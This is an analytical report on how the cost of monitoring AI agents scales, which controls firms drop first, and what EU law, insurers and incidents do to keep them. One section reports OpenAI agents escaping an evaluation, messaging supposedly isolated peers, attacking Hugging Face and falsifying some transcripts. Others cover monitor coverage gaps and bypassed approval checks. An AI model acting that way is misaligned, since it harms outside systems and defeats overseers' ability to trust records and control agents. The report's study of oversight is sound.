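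In Anthropic's data on other firms' agents, apparent human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, which looks like movement along a curve. Even at face value, the fall is too small to make human involvement grow much more slowly than the number of actions. If a complex task took ten times as many actions as a simple one, 7.7 times as many would have human involvement, an elasticity of 0.89. If it took a hundred times as many, the elasticity would be 0.94.

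The two percentages come from the same months, so a change in technology over time can't explain the difference between them, though people doing complex work may have adopted better tools sooner. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, which would lead the same person to oversee a smaller share of steps on longer tasks. Its second is that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who may oversee agents differently from other people. Comparing the same person's simple and complex tasks, with the same settings, would separate the two explanations. If the gap remained, the length of the task would be the likelier cause. Anthropic can't make that comparison for its API customers, because it can't see how experienced a user is. The percentages also don't show whether the risk stayed constant, so the lower share on complex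 tasks could reflect weaker oversight.

The closest evidence to a trend comes from Anthropic's staff, whose interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over roughly the same period, the longest Claude Code turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes. Together these changes give an elasticity of −0.84, but they are not directly comparable, because the interventions are an average for Anthropic's employees and the 45 minutes is a one-in-a-thousand turn among all users. The models also improved during those months, so part of the fall in interventions would have happened even if turns had not lengthened.

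### What data would settle it?

The other available figures don't directly measure how monitoring cost grows with autonomy. Apica's respondents reported observability budgets growing 28% a year while their data grew 3.7 times, which implies an elasticity of 0.19, but that data comes from all of a firm's software, not just its agents. Trębacz and colleagues mention that OpenAI has seen fewer code changes needing bug fixes after they were merged, which is close to a measure of remaining risk, but they give no numbers for this or for the cost of the automated reviews.

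Research on human oversight has mostly looked at easier cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, who gave their agents fairly small tasks and had generous budgets. Money and computing costs had little effect on how they supervised the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents capable of long runs.

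A single firm could do much better by randomly assigning similar jobs to several levels of autonomy, for example check-ins after 10, 30, 100 and 300 actions, while keeping the agent, the reviewer and the permissions the same. For each run it would record the minutes people spent, the reviewer's tokens, the storage and the waiting time, and convert them all to money. The elasticity is the slope of log cost against log run length. Repeating the experiment with wider permissions would show whether the same pattern holds.

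The firm would also have to measure the harm that gets through. It could plant safe imitations of dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, and audit a random sample of the actions that nobody reviewed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% miss rate and a 15% one, it would need about 700 planted actions at each level of autonomy. At 4 cents a review, a model could judge 700 of them for $28, so the main expense would be writing convincing examples. If the firm upgraded its reviewer during the experiment, it would need to run both versions side by side for a while. Otherwise, it could mistake the price difference between them for sublinear growth in monitoring cost.

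## Which controls do firms drop first under cost pressure?

Approval of individual actions seems to be the first control that people who work with agents give up, and they do it mainly to avoid interruptions. When firms need to save money, they more often cut back on records. There is much less evidence about cuts to testing and safety staff, and most of it comes from large AI companies, not from firms that only use agents.

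### Four ways to have less of a control

Suppose a retailer pays a clerk to approve every refund its AI agent proposes. To cut costs, the retailer could remove the control by letting all refunds through unchecked, reduce it by having the clerk check only one in ten, or replace it with something cheaper by having a model do the checking. A survey of whether firms check refunds would not distinguish a retailer that had just removed the control from one that never had it.

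These changes can save similar amounts but have very different effects on harm. In Anthropic's tester study, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and a model stopped 89%, so replacing the clerk with a model could reduce both spending and losses. If the clerk instead checked only a random tenth of refunds, the catch rate would probably fall by about nine-tenths.

Which control a firm drops first also depends on whether it is short of money or time. The budget holder notices a shortage of money, usually through an invoice, while a shortage of time is felt by whoever is waiting, such as a programmer with an idle agent or a team with a launch date. Approvals take paid staff time, but few firms charge a thirty-second approval to any budget, so a finance department looking for savings would find the log-storage bill long before the approvals.

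### Approvals

In usage data from June 2026, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written their own allow-rules, which let some kinds of shell command run without an approval prompt.

Only the 25% measures how often the control is off. The 62% includes anyone who has bypassed the checks, whether once or every day. It also includes users who turned off only some prompts. For example, a user who clicks "don't ask again" for the test command still gets prompts for everything else.

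An allow-rule that covers one harmless command can be sensible, but most people who wrote rules made them much broader. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow every command and 43% for rules with nearly the same effect, which appear to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule had one that let the agent run almost anything. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, partly because a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it.

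An outside count by the security company UpGuard (2026) found fewer broad permission rules, though they were still common. UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that programmers had published on GitHub. Of these, 14.5% let the agent run any Python script, 22.2% let it delete files and 19.7% let it push code to a shared repository, all without asking.

UpGuard counted files, each covering one project, while Anthropic counted people. A programmer who allows Python in one of ten projects counts as one person in Anthropic's figure, but only one of their ten files counts in UpGuard's. The files also date from January or earlier. Programmers usually keep these files private, so UpGuard's sample may contain more beginners and hobby projects than a firm would have.

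The rules don't seem to follow risk very closely. Deleting a file or publishing code can be hard to undo, so firms should want to keep those approvals, yet more files allowed deletion than allowed Python. Some users probably didn't know what they were allowing. In UpGuard's data, 29% of files let the agent freely use "find", a search command that can also run any other command.

People who know the technology well write similar rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python", though they give no percentage. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks switched off. Other users became frustrated and moved to Full Access mode to get fewer prompts. That mode also removes the sandbox's limits, which had never interrupted them.

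According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode's automated reviewer replaced a human check that those engineers were already starting to abandon. Engineers at Nuro, the self-driving company, hated "babysitting" prompts but couldn't skip permissions because of the security and legal risks. Garner Health's platform manager complained about maintaining lists of approved commands by hand.

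None of the three firms gives its AI bill as a reason for the change, though Gusto mentions productivity. All three are satisfied customers whom Anthropic chose to feature. Garner Health's manager attributes the firm's confidence to its records of agent activity and its fairly standard workflows, and says it would be very dangerous to have everyone build their own workflows without such records. At least one firm that relaxed its approvals therefore still relies on its records. A firm that cut both could not check an agent's actions beforehand or explain them afterwards.

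### Records

Most firms that monitor their software try to spend less on monitoring, though the best surveys cover all their software, not just AI agents. In Imply's *New Report Shows Observability Costs Rising Faster Than Value*, nearly 80% of teams at large enterprises filtered, archived or offloaded logs to control costs. Imply sells a cheaper way to store logs, and its announcement doesn't give the number of respondents.

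A firm that filters out a log before storing it can never read it, while one that archives the log can still retrieve it, but more slowly. *The Breaking Point for Observability Leaders* (Kaler, 2025) quotes an IT manager who admits to filtering out logs "that might be valuable later". In the same survey, 87% of respondents said slow searches of hard-to-reach data held up work such as detecting threats. If an agent is still sending customer lists to the wrong address, a record that takes a day to retrieve may be nearly as bad as no record.

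*The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (Dimensional Research, 2025) is a more detailed survey, sponsored by the observability vendor Elastic. It covers 526 managers with a say in buying observability tools at companies with more than 500 employees. Of these, 96% were taking steps to reduce observability costs, and respondents could select more than one measure.

| Measure | Share | Effect on the control | Who calls it risky |
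|---|---|---|---|
| Combining existing tools | 51% | Replaced | Neither |
| Monitoring only critical environments | 42% | Removed elsewhere | Both |
| Cheaper tools for less critical environments | 41% | Replaced | Dimensional Research |
| Software that transforms data before storage | 37% | Thinned or repackaged | Neither |
| Fewer data collectors | 33% | Thinned | Elastic |
| Sampling | 31% | Thinned | Neither |
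| Moving monitoring from the cloud to the firm's own servers | 29% | Replaced | Neither |
| Moving low-value logs to cheap storage | 28% | Replaced | Neither |

The 96% says little about lost oversight, because a firm that merged two overlapping tools would count towards it. A better number is the 42% that monitored only critical environments. Dimensional Research combines this with the 41% using cheaper tools to get 64% who took at least one of the two measures, which means that about 19% took both. Both companies warn that a fault in a minor system can spread to an important one. (The survey's option about data collectors also mentions "agents", but these are small programs that gather monitoring data, not AI agents.)

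Neither warning covers sampling, but it may be one of the worst choices for AI agents because it leaves most of their irreversible actions unrecorded. Limiting records to critical environments could also affect agents more than other software, since a firm may well class a new agent pilot as non-critical. The survey didn't ask about this.

Many respondents couldn't cut thorough records of their AI's activity because they didn't keep them yet. Only 8% had fully set up observability for the generative AI applications they built themselves, while 36% were setting it up and 41% planned to but hadn't started. The share with working systems has probably risen since the survey in 2025.

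Surprise bills may explain why teams cut records so readily. Dimensional Research says that 67% of respondents regularly had unexpected costs, but that figure combines the 56% who answered "occasionally" with the 11% who answered "frequently". *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a newer survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Cisco, which sells the Splunk observability software. In that survey, 60% thought unexpected billing spikes caused more strain than high regular costs, and 57% said monitoring data had cost more than the infrastructure it covered. Teams can reduce logging the same afternoon a surprise bill arrives by changing a filter, whereas they may have paid for red-teaming months earlier.

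Firms save little by cutting only their agents' records. The hypothetical firm from earlier sections spends $15,665 a month on monitoring, including $645 for traces and $3,470 for the outside red team. If it had to cut the total by a fifth, or $3,133, cancelling every trace would save only about a fifth of that amount, while skipping the red team would save enough by itself. Managers who cut records are presumably trying to reduce the much larger bill for all their software, and they may cut agents' traces along with the other records.

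### Reviewers, testers and safety teams

More software changes now go live without any review, human or automated. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use and finds a 31.3% rise in changes merged without review. It also reports a 16.2% rise in merged changes per developer. If both figures count changes per developer, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%, for example from 10% of changes to 11.3%. Faros doesn't give the actual starting level.

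Lack of time is the likelier cause here, because code was arriving faster than people could read it. The median wait before anyone started a review rose 156.6%. AI also replaced some human review, handling 25% of changes, up from none in an earlier and different sample. The reviews that took place had 25% more comments, though AI reviewers tend to write many comments. Faros recommends improving code before it reaches reviewers rather than simply hiring more of them, but that recommendation is also closer to what Faros sells.

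The evidence on review of agent-written code is less consistent. Amplifying (2026) examined merged agent-written changes in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. It found that 44.3% of 230 changes had no human reviewer in May and early June, compared with 54.5% of 268 between mid-July and mid-August 2026. That rise of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about nine, which assumes the changes are independent, though several may come from the same project. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend up to early 2026, so it isn't clear that people are reviewing less of agents' work.

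The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days with o3. People involved described the tests as less thorough and short of resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. If these anonymous accounts are right, this is a clear case of a company cutting back testing under time pressure. But OpenAI was testing a new model as its developer, and a firm deciding whether to retest its refund agent faces a different kind of deadline.

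Meta has gone furthest in replacing staff. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) describes internal documents, obtained by the American broadcaster NPR, about automating up to 90% of the company's privacy and social risk assessments. NPR's story, carried by the radio station WYSU (2025), gives a push to move faster against competitors as one reason. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to *Meta Cuts Over 100 Roles in Risk Division Amid Automation Push* (SightsIn Plus, 2025). *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports the company's explanation that technology could now handle routine processes.

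Those employees reviewed Meta's products, and nothing in the reports suggests that they supervised AI agents. The case still shows how a firm can pursue speed and savings with one decision. It doesn't show whether the automated assessments catch as many problems as the employees did, so it's unclear whether Meta gave up any protection.

A more famous case is weak evidence because the facts are disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, as part of "streamlining" before a stock-market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Engadget apologised for its earlier account in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which now says the only change was that the team's head left that role. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026),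 from The Next Web, notes that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its story.

Both sides agree that separate leaders handle biological and cyber risks, and The Next Web found no sign of job losses. A reorganisation could weaken oversight if nobody is responsible for overall risk, or improve it by putting risk assessment closer to the engineers. The public evidence does not support counting this one as a cut.

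Ordinary firms may have little testing to cut. Nearly a quarter of the respondents with live agents in LangChain's survey ran no evaluations, and Gibson reports that 56% of Cisco's respondents couldn't measure things like the quality of a model's answers. Some firms also lack spending controls. In *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, Plumb (2026) found that 21% of enterprises couldn't stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. Finance departments should want this control, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill overnight.

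### Cutting the agents instead

A firm under cost pressure can also keep its controls and use its agents less. Several large companies did something like this in 2026. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' AI use, and *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) puts Uber's limit at $1,500 per employee a month. Landymore also reports that the businesses that use AI most spend about $7,500 per employee a month, so a limit like Uber's would be a severe cut for them.

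Surveys differ on how often token costs lead firms to scale back AI. *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 89% of organisations in a survey by the data-platform company Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans in 2026 because of token costs. But EY (2026) surveyed 534 senior leaders in the United States in April and May, and among those whose organisations invested in AI and paid for tokens, 37% said the costs had led them to consider a wider rollout, while 15% were considering a narrower one.

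Both results could be right. Cloudera's 89% includes redesigns, so a firm that moved to a cheaper model and then doubled its number of agents would be included. EY's survey is also about five months older, and bills may have grown since. Only 64% of the leaders EY surveyed at organisations investing in AI said they both tracked token use and had clear spending limits, so some of the rest may not have known what expansion would cost.

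Cancelled projects are even harder to interpret. In an earlier survey of 1,500 architects and infrastructure managers, Cloudera (2026) found that 95% had delayed or cancelled AI initiatives, but it linked this to the limits of their data systems, not the cost of oversight. Of these figures, only Apica's 59% refers to respondents who ended or delayed an agent deployment because of monitoring costs.

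Using agents less can put more pressure on the controls that remain. If the hypothetical firm halved its runs to 50,000 a month, its model bill would fall from $50,000 to $25,000. Its monitoring bill would fall only from $15,665 to $12,315, because the test set, grading and red team would cost the same as before. Monitoring would rise from 31% of the model bill to 49%. A manager who judged the controls by that percentage would think they were getting more expensive just as the firm was trying to save, and would see the tests as the obvious problem.

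### Is it friction or cost?

The June data from Claude Code don't fit well with the idea that people drop approvals to reduce the AI bill. Manual approval uses almost no tokens, so a programmer who switches to bypassing the checks saves almost nothing on that bill. Under a monthly limit like Uber's, manual approval would be one of the cheapest controls to keep.

Human approval is expensive in staff time. Fifty approvals a day at thirty seconds each take 25 minutes, which costs $37.50 at $90 an hour. Recording fifty runs at half a cent each costs 25 cents. A firm that counted salaries would therefore save 150 times as much by dropping approvals as by dropping recording, and would drop approvals first even if nobody found them annoying.

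The two explanations differ more clearly over who makes the decision. If firms were saving on salaries, we would expect managers to order the change. In most of the evidence, individuals made it by clicking through a menu or editing a settings file, and at Nuro the change went against the company's security and legal interests. Friction therefore explains the approvals better than a deliberate attempt to save money. But Anthropic's data cover only what people clicked, not their reasons, and a programmer with a deadline may not distinguish the lost 25 minutes from the irritation.

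Anthropic could use data it already has to test whether price led users to bypass automated review. It stopped charging individual and Team plans for the review on 7 August 2026 and began making auto mode their default on 14 August. In the week between, the review was free but users still had to choose auto mode. If many people who had been bypassing the checks switched that week, price mattered. If they switched only when the default changed, habit probably mattered more. A small shift that week wouldn't settle the question, because some users would have needed time to notice the new price.

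Friction can't explain why firms keep fewer records, because storing a log doesn't interrupt anyone. The firms say they do it to save money, and there is no strong reason to doubt them. But Dimensional Research asked specifically about steps to reduce costs, so the answers can't show how many firms dropped records for other reasons, such as privacy.

Neither explanation accounts for the controls that people never switch on. UpGuard found that only 1.1% of settings files contained a deny rule, which forbids a type of action outright. Deny rules are free, and one against deleting whole folders would rarely get in the way. Claude Code offers to write an allow rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, but programmers have to think of deny rules themselves. A firm could add deny rules for everyone in an hour by giving them all the same settings, so their absence looks more like neglect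 than a budget decision.

### How readily firms give up each control

No study has followed the same firms through a budget cut and recorded which controls they dropped. The ranking below therefore combines evidence from different groups, and its lower positions are based mostly on judgement.

| Place | Control | What usually happens to it | Main pressure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
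| 1 | Human approval of single actions | Bypassed, thinned by broad rules or replaced by a model | Time and interruptions | Strong for coding agents, very little for other work |
| 2 | Detailed records | Filtered, sampled or moved to cheaper storage | Money | Moderate; two vendor surveys agree, but they cover all software |
| 3 | Human review of finished work | Skipped more often or shared with AI | Time | Mixed; trends differ between samples |
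| 4 | Evaluation and red-teaming | Shortened, or never bought | Time and lack of expertise | Weak; one press report about cuts at an AI developer |
| 5 | Risk and safety staff | Replaced by software or reorganised | Money and time | Weak; one clear case at Meta and a disputed one at OpenAI |
| 6 | Automated reviewers | Kept, and spreading | None visible so far | Weak; they are new and most users no longer pay for them |

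Testing could easily rank higher among the controls firms drop first. The surveys about cost-cutting went to people who manage observability, who had no reason to mention a cancelled red-team exercise. A firm that tests once a year can also drop a test by letting the date pass, which leaves no invoice or changed setting for a researcher to find.

It is harder to tell how early firms drop sandboxes. Codex users who choose Full Access give up the sandbox's limits along with the approval prompts, but OpenAI hasn't published how many do so. Whether firms keep a sandbox may depend less on its cost than on how often it interferes with ordinary work. One that stops an agent from downloading a routine package frustrates users just as an approval prompt does, but nobody has a reason to remove one that blocks too little.

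## What keeps firms from cutting monitoring further?

Incidents have most clearly led firms to add controls. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into another company in July 2026, and Amazon required peer review for some work after a disruption in its cloud business. European law will require certain firms to keep logs and assign people to oversee their agents, but lawmakers have postponed those duties until at least December 2027. Some insurers already require proof of testing, but many customers don't.

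### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some qualify because they are safety components of regulated products, and others because they are used in one of eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that screens job applications falls under employment, but a coding agent that repairs tests would normally fall outside all eight areas. The Act may therefore not cover much of the work where firms currently grant agents the most autonomy.

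Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, so the final version or a court could take a narrower view.

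*Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that a firm can also take on the heavier duties of a provider by building its own agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. Adding an approval gate doesn't remove these duties, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Splitting the job among several agents probably won't either, because the Commission would assess components that jointly influence a decision as one system, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

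The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the Act's term for firms that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system itself to be able to record events automatically.

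Meeting the logging duty costs little at the list prices given earlier. Langfuse's Pro plan stores traces for far longer than six months. LangSmith's longest standard period is 180 days, one to four days short of six months, so a firm relying on it would have to export its traces to cover the difference. Datadog's 90 days would leave a gap of about three months. A firm that recorded every run and then deleted nine in ten to save space would presumably break the rule.

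The cost of human oversight could vary widely. Suppose an agent screens 10,000 job applications a month. At $90 an hour, a trained person who checks its work one day a week would cost about $3,120 a month, whereas spending five minutes on every application would cost $75,000. Article 26 doesn't set how many decisions a firm must check. It lets firms organise their own staff to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies, so the provider's instructions may determine most of the cost.

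These duties were due to start for the eight areas on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. It describes the compliance burden so far as "heavier than expected", but its explanation for the delay doesn't quantify it.

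A system already in use when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. A firm that launches a CV-screening agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for some time without these duties. Firms often replace the models underlying their agents, so the exemption may be short-lived if regulators treat a new model as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

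*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't yet meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends starting with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. If regulators accept the paper's conclusion, a firm with such an agent would have to pay for more detailed monitoring or give the agent less freedom.

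### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

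OpenAI had suitable monitors but hadn't switched them on for these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its monitor for internal coding agents covered nearly all of their traffic, but that figure didn't include evaluations.

| Work at OpenAI | Monitoring of agents' reasoning before | Requirement afterwards |
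|---|---|---|
| Training runs in which models practise using tools | Many of the most advanced runs | All, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations with tools | None on those in the incident | All, for the same models |
| All other use of tools by Astra-class models | Not given | All |

OpenAI also set up alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Somebody therefore has to be reachable at all hours, and the cost of that depends little on how many agents are running. The company wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

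This is good evidence that an incident can change a rule, and probably a budget too. OpenAI says it has put significantly more computing into monitoring, moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at "significant cost and delays", but it gives no amounts. It partly attributes the changes to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so it might have added some of this monitoring even without the break-in.

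OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight, specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so the estimate probably overstates how well the original monitor would have done. The outside investigators can't settle this, because their six days on site didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes. They took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

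More monitoring alone might not have been enough. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so a firm that relies on traces needs to keep agents from altering them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

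### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Its article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, attributes the rule to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops. One of the outages kept customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours.

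Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools "false". It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied requiring senior approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

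Internal documents describe a broader measure, "temporary safety practices" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers, according to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, which cites Business Insider. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that an early version of a meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the outages, but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Extra checks on critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, would be consistent with Amazon's denial of an AI-specific rule. It therefore seems likely that Amazon temporarily tightened its controls, but the senior sign-off rule remains disputed.

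Such checks can be expensive. If each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week and each change took a colleague 15 minutes to review, the reviews would cost about $75,000 a week at $90 an hour, or nearly $1 million over 90 days. Preventing one six-hour failure of Amazon's checkout would almost certainly be worth more than that. But if Amazon's account is right, reviewing AI-written code wouldn't have prevented any of these outages. The company had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, so the remaining employees may have had to take time from other work to do the extra reviews.

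The control is clearer in an earlier case at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon confirms that it added a human check, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, after a disruption to a cost-tracking service in December 2025. It considers the disruption minor, blames misconfigured access permissions, and argues that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. But a senior employee quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* says engineers let an AI agent fix a problem without intervention, and calls the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

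### Insurers and customers

Insurance could reduce monitoring if it came without conditions. An uninsured firm breaks even on requiring approval for a routine action if a harmful one would cost it about $5,500. If an insurer paid 90% of every loss, the firm would save only a tenth as much by preventing one, and the break-even loss would rise to about $55,000. The insurer therefore has good reason to demand controls or charge more to firms that lack them.

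Some insurers do require proof of AI penetration testing, and 44% of Pentera's respondents said they had to provide it. That requirement can protect a testing budget from cuts, because a firm that cancels its test may lose its insurance. The hypothetical firm's outside red team costs about $41,600 a year, so keeping it would make sense if cancelling raised the premium by more than that, even if the team never found a flaw. The survey doesn't show whether better results lower the premium, or whether insurers check that firms fix the flaws that tests find.

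Customers have been less strict, and most organisations in Cobalt's research didn't require proof of security testing from vendors. The EU's rules could change that, because a bank that uses a vendor's high-risk agent will have to monitor it and can't do so well without access to records. But the bank only has to keep logs that are under its control, so it could also leave logs with the vendor and have less to store. Claude Code already works somewhat like this, since reviews done on Anthropic's servers have no separate entries in the customer's debug log.

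Customers can also affect a firm's controls through audits. At Bashi AI, a security audit helped keep the rule that code changes need approval, but it didn't ensure that a person looked at each change.

### Controls that catch harm, or controls that are easy to document?

There is a strong case that outside requirements mostly produce paperwork. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a competent person to oversee the system but doesn't set a share of mistakes that person must catch. A firm could replace its automated reviewer with a tired employee, lower its catch rate from 89% to 13.6%, and find it easier to show an inspector that a human was in charge. One practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

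Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but the deployer decides how many approval requests an employee handles each day.

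Logs can be similarly incomplete. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many serious failures, such as confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight. Bashi AI's approval records, for example, named the account that approved each change but didn't show whether a person or an agent had used it.

The opposing view is that documentation can help firms catch harm when it specifies who has to act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns firms that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, what they can decide, what triggers an intervention and where they should escalate a problem. OpenAI lacked clear enough rules of this kind in May, when its staff saw early signs of the misbehaviour but the warning didn't reach the right people. OpenAI's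 response included clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop a run.

On current evidence, incidents do more than outside requirements to make firms fund controls that catch harm, because after an incident the firm knows what went wrong and wants to avoid a repeat. But firms then tend to fund protection against the last failure, and only after someone has been harmed. Legal and insurance requirements can apply before anything goes wrong, but they favour controls that an outsider can verify from a document, such as a six-month log or a certificate of testing.

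Regulators and insurers could narrow that gap by asking for catch rates, the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop. A firm could measure these by planting imitations of dangerous actions, and an employee who approved everything would score zero. The result would be as easy to file as an organisational chart.
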